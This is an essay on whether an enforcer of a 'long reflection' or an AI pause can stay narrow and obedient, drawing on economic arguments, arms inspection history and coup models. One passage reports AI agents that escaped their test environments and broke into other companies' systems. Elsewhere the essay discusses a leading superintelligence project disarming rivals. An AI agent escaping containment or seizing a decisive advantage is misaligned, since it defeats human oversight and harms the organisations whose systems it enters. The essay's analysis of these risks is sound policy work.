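Some critics of the long reflection think nobody should have the power to stop every irreversible move. They reject the premise that people need such an enforcer to deliberate safely, and they think one that strong would be the greater danger. They still want ordinary police, courts and armies, but nothing above them with authority over the whole world.

### When ordinary change is irreversible

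The economist Robin Hanson (2021) points out in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that people's small choices tend to shift in the same direction. Within a few decades, they can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be extremely hard, even if still possible in principle. The growth of cities is one example.

Hanson thinks irreversible change of this kind is common. An international body might reduce the risk of nuclear war or pandemics by watching a few weapons and laboratories. But it would need far stronger and more intrusive powers to stop ordinary changes from accumulating for centuries, and he says such a body really would deserve the name "world government".

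Defenders of the reflection can reply that they would forbid only a small class of actions. Ord hopes to reach existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", in a passage that Hanson quotes. MacAskill's examples of events to delay are the creation of a world government, the building of AGI and early attempts to settle space, as quoted in a critical article from AIER, a free-market think tank. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute wrote of reflecting before "an irreversible decision of immense importance" (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). People could still move to cities under any of these versions.

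This answers much of Hanson's objection, but only if the list stays short. Ord's own examples of potentially irreversible actions include genetic improvements to human biology. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that institutions and distributions of power can also become locked in. An enforcer that watched for large rockets could inspect a limited number of launch sites. If it also had to watch for genetic changes, it would need access to every fertility clinic. Having to watch for shifts in power as well could justify inspecting almost anything.

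Hanson also worries that the reflection might never end. People would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if 20 blocs of countries must all agree to end it, and each independently has a 90% chance of wanting to, the chance that they all agree is about 12%.

One remedy would be to let the reflection lapse on a fixed date unless people renewed it. But if renewal required a strong consensus, a small group could instead end the reflection too early by blocking renewal. Renewal by simple majority would avoid both problems, but one generation's majority could end the reflection for everyone who came later.

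### Growth, markets and elections

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that humanity should rely on markets and democracy even in a future of advanced AI and space colonies. They compare people who worry about the far future to Marx, who noticed that industrialization could push down wages and concentrate wealth, but wrongly concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis. Liberal societies responded with welfare states and new kinds of work that nobody could have predicted in detail.

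Goldstein and Salib object to a long reflection mainly because of economic growth. At 3% a year, world output would be roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. Growth on that scale brings radical change, so they argue that people could spend 200 years preparing for the change only by first blocking it. Slower growth would not solve the problem over longer periods. Even at 0.1% a year, output would multiply about 22,000 times over MacAskill's 10,000 years.

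People could get richer while they debated whether to settle the galaxy, because growth is not itself an irreversible move. But growth makes forbidden moves more affordable. A launch that would cost a tenth of world output today would cost about 0.03% of output in an economy 360 times as large. Many more governments and companies could then pay for one, so the enforcer would have to watch more of them or hold back growth.

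MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, accepts that superintelligence might make the reflection quite short. But the same AI could also speed up growth. If output doubled every year, it would be 360 times larger in under nine years.

Goldstein and Salib ask what happens if a superintelligence finishes the reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. If the AI could only argue for its conclusions in public, it might struggle to persuade anyone.

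Goldstein and Salib also suggest that liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, because debate and changes of mind are a normal part of markets and democracy. Voters don't have to know which policy is best to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they expect to have another chance. They think the ability to remove leaders will matter even more in the far future, when policies will be harder to judge in advance and a long-lived dictator could entrench a mistake for much longer.

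As with Popper's elections, this works only on mistakes that people can still correct. Goldstein and Salib think the first claims to space may be among them. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners can sell resources to people who have better uses for them, and hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up companies that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

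But Standard Oil could not have ignored the order, because the American government had the means to enforce it. A company that had settled another solar system might be out of reach of every government on Earth. A government that could still reach it would have much of the power that critics fear in a guardian.

Liberal states already have armed enforcers, so the guardian's dilemma arises inside them too. If every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could produce the most voters and effectively buy elections. Goldstein and Salib therefore consider limiting AIs' share of the vote or their reproduction. Limits on reproduction would give the enforcers more work, since they would have to detect illegal copies and shut them down.

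Goldstein and Salib's case for markets also depends on what makes a life go well. According to the standard theorems, trade without market failures leads to an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Ord notes in the discussion below MacAskill's essay that such an outcome could still be great for one person and miserable for eight billion. Goldstein and Salib would correct this by taxing the rich and giving to the poor.

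That does not help beings with no money or votes, such as the farm animals in Ord's example of present moral failure. They would benefit only if people's values changed. Goldstein and Salib are less worried about value lock-in, because markets can benefit even selfish people. They concede that lock-in might matter more if welfare consists of something other than satisfied preferences. Ord suspects that many present preferences are mistaken, so a system that satisfies them efficiently would not address his main concern.

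### Has anyone ever been dominant?

Goldstein and Salib also reply to an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of values indefinitely. The argument assumes a "dominant institution" whose military and economic supremacy nobody contests. Goldstein and Salib say that no such institution has ever existed, and that liberal democracies have elections, separated powers and individual rights partly to prevent one from arising. They see no obvious reason why people in such societies would agree to create one.

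This is a good reason to doubt that the world would agree to create a dominant institution. However, an actor with a large enough lead in AI would not need anyone's agreement. As Forethought's notes on a de facto world government describe, the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else. Doing so would end pluralism even if no guardian had ever existed.

The historical record is also more reassuring about the next two centuries than about the next hundred. A common way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession. If $n$ centuries have passed without a dominant institution, the rule gives the chance that another $m$ will too as

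$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

States have existed for about 50 centuries. With $n = 50$, the chance of avoiding a dominant institution is about 96% over the next 200 years but only about 34% over 10,000 years. These figures assume that future centuries will be like past ones. The real chances would be lower if AGI makes dominance easier, and higher if Goldstein and Salib are right that liberal institutions, which are only a few centuries old, make it harder.

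### What it would take to enforce an AI pause

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose raised similar concerns about proposals to pause AI development. Barnett thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but he expected people to keep extending it because they might never be able to prove a new AI system safe.

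His example is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually closed all its nuclear plants. But Germany had planned to abandon nuclear power years before the accident. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, by contrast, ended quickly. A temporary ban seems most likely to become permanent when a strong political movement already wants a permanent ban.

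Barnett also argued that a pause would become harder to enforce. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a hardware ban raised it elevenfold, it could return to its old level in about a decade. Better algorithms, which small teams can discover, would also reduce the hardware needed. An enforcer would therefore have to police research and even the exchange of ideas.

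He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, much like the one in Bostrom's illustration of preventive policing. He would prefer such a state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think the evidence at the time showed that one was coming. He also feared that the damage to people's trust and political culture would outlast the pause, as the effects of communist rule have persisted in eastern Germany.

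Belrose thought governments were unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause, because each could gain a lot by cheating. If they did enforce one, she expected that to increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. If only some countries paused, developers could move to countries with looser rules.

She also worried about what would happen when a pause ended. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, the same money would buy about 16 times as much computing power after ten years. Developers could start using all of it at once, and one or a few AI systems might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. A pause could then produce the kind of decisive lead that an enforcer of a long reflection would be meant to prevent.

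Supporters of a pause could reduce this danger by also restricting chip production and by lifting the limits gradually. Watching the few factories that make advanced chips would also take much less policing than controlling ideas, at least until ordinary computers became powerful enough. So Barnett and Belrose make a stronger case against a pause lasting generations than against one lasting a few years.

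### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal than the long reflection. He calls it viatopia, a stage at which society is heading for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares humanity to lost travelers who climb to higher ground before choosing a route. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. Another might be a world of many communities that have different ideals and let people leave freely.

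He contrasts this with aiming for a utopia, which he thinks would look terrible to wiser descendants, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He argues that the second approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of conditions for a viatopia includes very low catastrophic risk, keeping many futures possible, and debates in which better arguments win. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. That seems to require some kind of protection, but he does not say who would provide it.

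MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He places a best feasible outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

Goldstein and Salib object to this threshold. They imagine a small group with good morals that could try to seize power, end democracy and guide society indefinitely. The group has a 20% chance of success, which would eventually produce a society worth 50% of the maximum, enough to count as a viatopia. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45%. Seizing power has an expected value of only 10%, but it is the only option that could lead to a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option a supporter of viatopia should choose, or whether the answer would change if keeping markets and democracy guaranteed only 15%.

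The example shows why nobody should simply maximize the chance of passing the 50% mark. But MacAskill's definition doesn't require this, and a person who compared expected values would choose 45% over 10%. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, so people who think a seizure of power spoils whatever follows can deny that it could lead to a near-best future.

Goldstein and Salib face a version of the same problem. They favor whichever institutions produce the most value on average. If liberalism guaranteed only 15% of the maximum, seizing power would pass their test once its chance of success exceeded 30%. Their opposition therefore depends on their prediction that such attempts usually fail or turn out badly.

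### How many moves, and how likely?

The dispute depends partly on how many moves are irreversible. If later generations could trade, tax or break up the first claims to space, as Goldstein and Salib expect, settling space would not need a guardian, and an enforcer might have little to prevent besides extinction and a dominant superintelligence. If Hanson is right that ordinary life produces irreversible changes every few decades, an enforcer that tried to stop them all would have to control ordinary life.

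It also depends on how likely any one actor is to make such a move. Suppose only three actors could do it. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so within 200 years is about 0.6%. Few people would accept a world government to remove a risk that small. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, the figure rises to about 45%, and having no guardian is also a dangerous gamble.

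## Can an enforcer be kept to a narrow task?

Hanson expects an enforcer's list of forbidden acts to grow until it amounts to world government. Whether he is right depends on whether a power to block can stay separate from a power to command. If it can, people could have an enforcer that only stops irreversible moves. The third premise of the guardian's dilemma, that superior force can always serve other ends, would then be false.

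An agency might be given only the power to order AI training runs above a fixed size to stop, and to cut off electricity to any data center that refuses. Even if it could not tax, legislate or arrest anyone, it could come to rule by selling exemptions, deciding what counts as forbidden, or keeping the forbidden technology for itself.

### How blocking turns into commanding

A firm that expects to earn $10 billion from a forbidden training run will pay almost that much for permission. Instead of money, the agency could ask the firm to hand over its customers' messages or to stop funding an opposition party. When James II of England exempted Catholic officers from the law that barred them from office, he similarly gained an officer corps that owed its position to him.

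Competition between firms would strengthen the agency. Suppose an exemption is worth 10 to a firm if no rival has one. If every firm has one, each gains only 2, and a firm that goes without while its rivals are exempt loses 8. An exemption therefore leaves a firm 10 better off whether or not its rivals have one, so each firm will pay up to 10 for it. If they all pay 10, each ends up 8 worse off than under a ban with no exemptions. The firms might therefore prefer a ban that nobody could waive, but such a ban would also block large training runs for medicine and other harmless purposes.

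The agency would also need some say over what is forbidden, because better algorithms erode any fixed limit. The multi-sovereign version of MAIM faces the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a slower rate than that proposal does, with the computation needed for a given capability falling to a third each year. Even at that rate, a limit of $10^{24}$ operations would have to fall to $10^{22}$ in about four years to block the same systems. If the agency began by watching every group of more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025), it would have to watch single chips after two and a half years.

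An honest agency would therefore have to keep extending its reach just to do the same job. Few outsiders could tell it apart from a dishonest agency that gave the same reasons for expanding.

Finally, the agency might build the AI it forbids. Its inspectors would have to see a firm's code and data to judge a training run, so they would learn how to repeat it. The better the ban worked on everyone else, the more the agency could gain by breaking it, because its rivals would not be advancing. It might start for a good reason, such as needing better AI to find hidden data centers.

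Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members to acquire them but recognizes five countries that already had them as nuclear-weapon states. Those five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which decides how to punish violations. The treaty obliges them to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but more than fifty years later all five still have nuclear weapons.

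### Courts

Some institutions can block powerful people without ruling them. In *The Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure for American judges by arguing that they had little power. The executive commands the armed forces and the legislature controls the money, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive even to carry out their decisions. Hamilton concluded that the courts alone could never endanger the people's liberty, but that people would have everything to fear if the courts united with either of the other branches.

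Critics objected that a court able to strike down laws must be superior to the legislature, much the same inference as in Hobbes's regress. Hamilton answered that the people are superior to both, so judges who follow the constitution instead of a statute are only obeying the higher instruction. This is a good answer about who has the right to the last word, but it is less convincing about who has it in practice, because the judges also decide what the constitution means.

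Two cases from American history support what he said about force. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and federal troops drove the Cherokee out six years later. In 1957, when Arkansas resisted a court order to desegregate a school in Little Rock, President Eisenhower sent soldiers, and the order took effect.

Judges have little opportunity to sell exemptions, since the losing side can appeal, and they have no use for a factory they close. But they have greatly extended what counts as forbidden. The US Supreme Court has ruled on segregation, contraception and abortion, none of which the Constitution mentions. People have tolerated this partly because judges cannot enforce their rulings themselves. A body can apparently extend its rules a long way without becoming a ruler, as long as someone else controls the force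 and can refuse to use it.

### Inspectors

International inspectors are closer to what a long reflection would need. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the ban on chemical weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Both bodies find violations but leave serious punishment to states, usually acting through the Security Council.

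**North Korea.** In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated that it had done so several times. After seeing American satellite images, the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Security Council did little more than urge it to comply. In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program, and inspectors monitored the freeze. It expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found evidence of the false declaration early, but nobody with the power to stop the program was willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

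During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and accounted for the uranium Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment program, partly in other buildings at the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council let the IAEA and a special UN commission go almost anywhere, backed by sanctions and the threat of bombing. They found and dismantled the nuclear program.

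The stronger inspections also served other purposes. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. The Security Council had promised to lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq had given up its forbidden weapons, but in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that this would be enough. So the power to enforce a weapons ban had become a way to pressure a whole government. In March 2003, the IAEA correctly reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, but the United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

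**Syria.** In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the United States threatened airstrikes and Syria agreed to join the chemical weapons ban. The OPCW oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year. Syria had not declared everything, and a sarin attack in 2017 killed about 90 people. Later that year, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to give the organization new authority to identify those responsible for attacks.

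### Design or weakness?

The inspectors were limited partly by design and partly by their lack of power over governments. States deliberately separated finding a violation from punishing it, largely because they didn't want an agency that could coerce them. Many of the other limits reflected what the inspectors couldn't make governments accept. The IAEA already had a legal right to ask for special inspections in the 1980s, but in practice it kept to the sites that Iraq had declared.

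If the inspectors had an army, they would no longer need permission to enter a building, and no government could expel them. Their mandate would still cover only nuclear or chemical weapons, but nobody could hold them to it. Most of what keeps these bodies narrow in practice therefore depends on their weakness. Iraq after 1991 is the closest case to a test, because the inspectors there had armies behind them. They largely kept to their task, but the governments that controlled the armies went beyond it.

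Separating the inspector from the punisher also does not restrain the punisher. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The board had not asked for either attack. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

The record is better than these failures suggest. Inspectors make cheating slower and more expensive, and of the NPT's 191 members, only North Korea, which has announced its withdrawal, has built a bomb after joining. That is a very good result for nuclear weapons, because the world can survive one more country with a bomb. That record would be much less reassuring if a single successful violation ended humanity's deliberation. Scher and colleagues make the same point about superintelligence, which they believe must not happen "even once".

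### Two proposals and the force they need

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to be catastrophic. Their draft would halt progress toward it, possibly for decades, until developers can proceed safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a global moratorium, but the MIRI draft gives much more detail about who would do what.

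MacAskill made a far smaller proposal in a note that Forethought published in January 2026. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts decided that AI was about to speed up technological progress dramatically. It would also host a convention to draft treaties, and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

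| | Scher and colleagues | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above $10^{24}$ operations, and research that advances toward superintelligence | Frontier AI development in participating countries |
| For how long | Possibly decades | One month, unless the convention extends it |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | Experts choose the date; the United States would probably dominate the talks |
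| Force against a country that refuses | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes if necessary | None |

The MIRI draft handles some of the dangers of a blocking power well. A technical body would run the system under a council initially made up of the United States and China. The body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Both countries would be under the same ban as everyone else, and each would keep spying on the other, so the enforcer would find it hard to keep the forbidden technology secretly.

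The draft is weaker when the two countries agree, or when one of them is the suspect. A surprise inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of itself. Together they could approve training runs above the limit, and could amend the agreement without any other member's consent. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so each government could demand something in return from any other country that wanted to train a medium-sized model.

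The draft also lets any member use force against a suspected project as a last resort, if there is "credible evidence". The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council would review the attack afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The technical body would resemble the IAEA, but the two countries above it would have the power both to judge and to use force, the combination that Hamilton feared.

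Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and suggest limiting misuse through shared control, transparency and narrowly defined powers. They also insist that the ban on research is necessary, for much the same reason that Barnett expected a long pause to require policing ideas. Their draft therefore expands the enforcer's powers now, by forbidding some research, in the hope of not having to monitor everybody's computers later.

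How much force an enforcer would need depends on what governments believe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them too would have no reason to cheat. It adds that war could be justified against a country that pressed ahead anyway. If leaders shared this belief, an enforcer would seldom have to act. But the argument does not apply to every irreversible move. A government that claimed the galaxy would expect to gain from it, as would one that built a superintelligence it believed it could control.

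MacAskill's convention avoids the problem of force by stopping only those who are willing to stop. Its month-long pause would work if the United States were well over a month ahead of its rivals. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. A month is also too short for the pause itself to give anybody much control over others.

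But the convention's agenda extends well beyond its pause to the resources of space, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police. The treaties would need enforcing long after the month was over, and MacAskill acknowledges that by then the United States might be too powerful for anyone to make it comply. He replies that it might keep its promises anyway, or that the delegates could agree to continue AI development as an international project. His proposal postpones the choice of an enforcer until people know more about the dangers, but by then they might have less freedom to choose.

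### What exists in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before that date (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

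In early November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters that companies must report such incidents and had been doing so, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and that formal investigations were possible.

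The EU's list of forbidden AI uses has already grown. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes a new ban that took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. Few people will object to this ban. EU legislators added it, the Commission is drafting guidelines on how the bans apply, and companies can challenge the Commission's fines in court, which is better than letting an enforcer write its own list.

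Europe would struggle to prevent irreversible moves, mainly because its power depends on access to its market. A fine of 3% would not deter a company that expected to dominate the world with a superintelligence, and the company could finish training the system in another country before offering anything to European customers.

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments include internal controls, a team to check them and independent outside reviews, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* indicates that the accord seems to have no legal force, and the federal task force that President Trump announced five days later had no stated role in enforcing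 it. An arrangement like this can hardly turn into tyranny, but a company could simply break its promises.

On 25 September, the United States and China, the two countries that would have to run MIRI's agreement, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would also aim to share good practice in testing models and keep human judgment in control, as Mint reported in *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Under the announced terms, either country could warn the other about a dangerous training run, but neither would have the right to inspect or stop it.

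## Can an enforcer be both strong and obedient?

International inspectors keep to their task largely because they are too weak to do much else. An enforcer that could stop an unwilling government would be more like an army, which is by far the kind of enforcer people know most about. Sweden's army could presumably have seized Stockholm at any point in the past century and has never tried, while Bolivia has had more than twenty coup attempts since 1950.

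In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver asked how a country can have soldiers "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" who still do only what civilians authorize. An army can fail to meet this standard by arresting the president, losing a war, or refusing to fight one.

No Left Turns' *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007) credits Samuel Huntington with the first systematic theory of the problem. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he proposed making military officers a distinct profession with its own area of authority. Civilians decide whether to fight and for what purpose, and officers decide how. In return for this autonomy, officers stay out of politics and serve whichever government legitimately holds office. Huntington called this "objective" control. Under "subjective" control, a party or class fills the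 officer corps with its own supporters, so the army is obedient only until a different group takes power.

Samuel Finer objected in 1962 that professional pride can also push soldiers into politics, because they may come to see themselves as servants of the nation and the government of the day as an obstacle. Chile's army was among the most professional in Latin America and had left government to civilians for about four decades before it overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973. Huntington's defenders could reply that an army stops being professional when it stages a coup, but that would make "professional" mean "obedient", and professionalism could then no longer explain why armies obey.

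In *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) looked back on the debate and put more weight on norms, especially the norm that "civilians have the right to be wrong". Under this norm, officers may argue against a foolish policy, but then they carry it out. The historian Richard Kohn (1997) similarly wrote that the military's purpose is "to defend society, not to define it". This is very close to what a long reflection would need from its enforcer.

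But like Popper's elections, the right to be wrong suits mistakes that people can correct later. If the enforcer's civilian superiors order it to stand aside while one country claims the galaxy, obeying would make their decision permanent, but its officers could refuse only by taking the decision for themselves. Maurer (2025) examines a similar conflict in American law, in which a president gives an apparently lawful order to use force that would violate citizens' liberties. He argues that traditional theory and military criminal law create the conditions for this conflict but don't show how to avoid it. So people don't want complete obedience from an army either, and officers have to judge which orders deserve it.

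### Why a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that generals who take power must then deal with the ruler's enemy themselves. They say the usual reasoning about the dilemma leaves this out. In that reasoning, a dangerous enemy forces a ruler to build a strong army, which then endangers the ruler.

Their model has two players, a ruler and a general, who act in the following order.

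1. The ruler chooses a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him.
2. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup against the ruler's own guards.
3. The enemy attacks. The general fights it if he stayed loyal or won his coup, and the ruler fights it without him if the coup failed.

The enemy can be a foreign state or a rebel movement at home. Let $S$ be the army's strength and $E$ the enemy's, and set the strength of the ruler's guards at 1. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Holding power is worth 1 to the general, serving loyally is worth $b$, and attempting a coup costs him $c$. Anyone who loses a fight gets nothing. The general therefore stays loyal if

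$$b\,\frac{S}{S+E} \;\geq\; \frac{S}{S+1}\cdot\frac{S}{S+E} - c.$$

The right-hand side has two fractions because a plotter has to win twice. McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0.30$. With those values, an army four times as strong as the guards would behave as follows.

| Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | What the general does |
|---|---|---|---|
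| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Attempts a coup |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Attempts a coup |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Stays loyal |

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup by limiting the army. In this example, after accounting for cost, a ruler facing an enemy of strength 1 wants an army of strength 3 but can safely have one of only about 2.2. Against an enemy of strength 4, the ruler wants an army of strength 4 and could safely have one of nearly 4.5. The stronger enemy therefore removes the conflict between safety from the army and safety from the enemy, but the ruler's chance of surviving falls from about 69% to 50%.

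McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects an enemy of strength 4 and builds an army to match will face a coup if the enemy's real strength is 1. Keeping the army at 2.2 would prevent the coup, but that army would have a 35% chance of beating the stronger enemy. If the ruler had to choose between these two sizes and ignored their cost, the larger army would be worth the risk only if the ruler was at least 82% sure that the enemy was strong.

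They also reject the common view that dictators prefer incompetent generals. A competent general costs no more than an incompetent one, while weapons are expensive, so a ruler who fears a coup does better to hire a good general and give him fewer weapons. A ruler can also pick generals from groups that already do well under the regime and so have less to gain from a coup. In South Africa under apartheid, for example, only white soldiers could serve in combat roles.

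Some evidence suggests that outside danger reduces coups. Varun Piplani and Caitlin Talmadge found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and Cemal Eren Arbatli and Ekim Arbatli found the same for international crises. McMahon and Slantchev think their model explains both results, because a war leaves little room for disagreement about how serious the enemy is. But Piplani and Talmadge thought that war gives plotters fewer opportunities and makes it harder for them to know who will join. Arbatli and Arbatli thought that crises rally people around the ruler and make his promises to the army more believable. The two findings don't show which of these explanations is right.

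Recent coups in West Africa also fit the model badly. According to VOA's *By The Numbers*, the officers who seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2022 and in Niger the following year justified their coups partly by citing their governments' failure to stop an Islamist insurgency. McMahon and Slantchev assume that the army fights equally well whoever is in power, but these officers claimed otherwise. If taking over would let the general double the army's strength, then with an enemy of strength 4, a coup would be worth about 0.23 to him instead of 0.10, and he would no longer stay loyal. A strong enemy can therefore cause a coup if the soldiers think they are losing because of the government.

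The model also excludes the kind of officer Huntington had in mind, who would be ashamed to rule or regards a coup as treason. McMahon and Slantchev assume that $b + c$ is less than 1 for every general, so that each would take power if he were certain of keeping it. Huntington's officer may have a $c$ large enough to keep him loyal with or without an enemy. Sweden's long peace without coups is easier to understand if the country has many such officers.

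### Soldiers who stand aside

Soldiers who would never stage a coup can also bring down a ruler by declining to put down an uprising. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A new government usually needs a competent army and keeps it, so the officers have little to lose when the dictator falls. Only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite, officers included, gives them a strong reason to fight for him.

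In the example above, loyalty is worth 0.125 to the general when the enemy has strength 4. If he expected the rebels to leave him a post worth 0.15, he would do better to keep his troops in their barracks. Tunisia's army made roughly this choice in January 2011, when it refused to save President Ben Ali and survived his fall intact. Officers can also remove the ruler themselves. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion* reports that an elite unit in Madagascar removed the president during a mass uprising in October 2025 and installed a colonel as leader.

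For an enforcer of a long reflection, officers who stand aside could be a more serious weakness than coups. Its officers would probably fight hard to stop a superintelligence they expected to kill them, but they would have less reason to stop a government that was about to claim the galaxy and had secretly promised them a share. However, soldiers who are free to stand aside can also refuse to arrest a parliament, so training them never to do so would remove a protection against the enforcer itself.

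Some armed groups stay loyal to their leaders for decades. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by victorious rebels seldom broke down and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. To win a long war, a rebel leader has to trust his commanders with real power. By the time they win, they have good reason to believe one another's promises. Rebel regimes also replace the old state's army with their own and are more likely to appoint a defense minister, who is typically a senior member of the rebellion.

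Rebels who win a long war may have been unusually united from the start, so the fighting might explain less than Meng and Paine suggest. In any case, like the captains in Myerson's court, these commanders restrain their leader for their own benefit, not the population's.

### How often coups happen and why they work

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, created a dataset of coups that many researchers use. They define a coup attempt as an open and illegal effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and they call it successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at over 490 attempts, about half of them successful. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026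 and warn that larger revisions are coming.

The totals depend heavily on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, along with 281 conspiracies that never became attempts.

By Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, the average country has had roughly a 4% chance of an attempt in any year and a 2% chance of a successful one. The risk has varied enormously, and an enforcer would presumably be designed more carefully than most armies. But even if its yearly risk of a successful coup were twenty times lower than average, at 0.1%, it would have only about a 61% chance of going 500 years without one.

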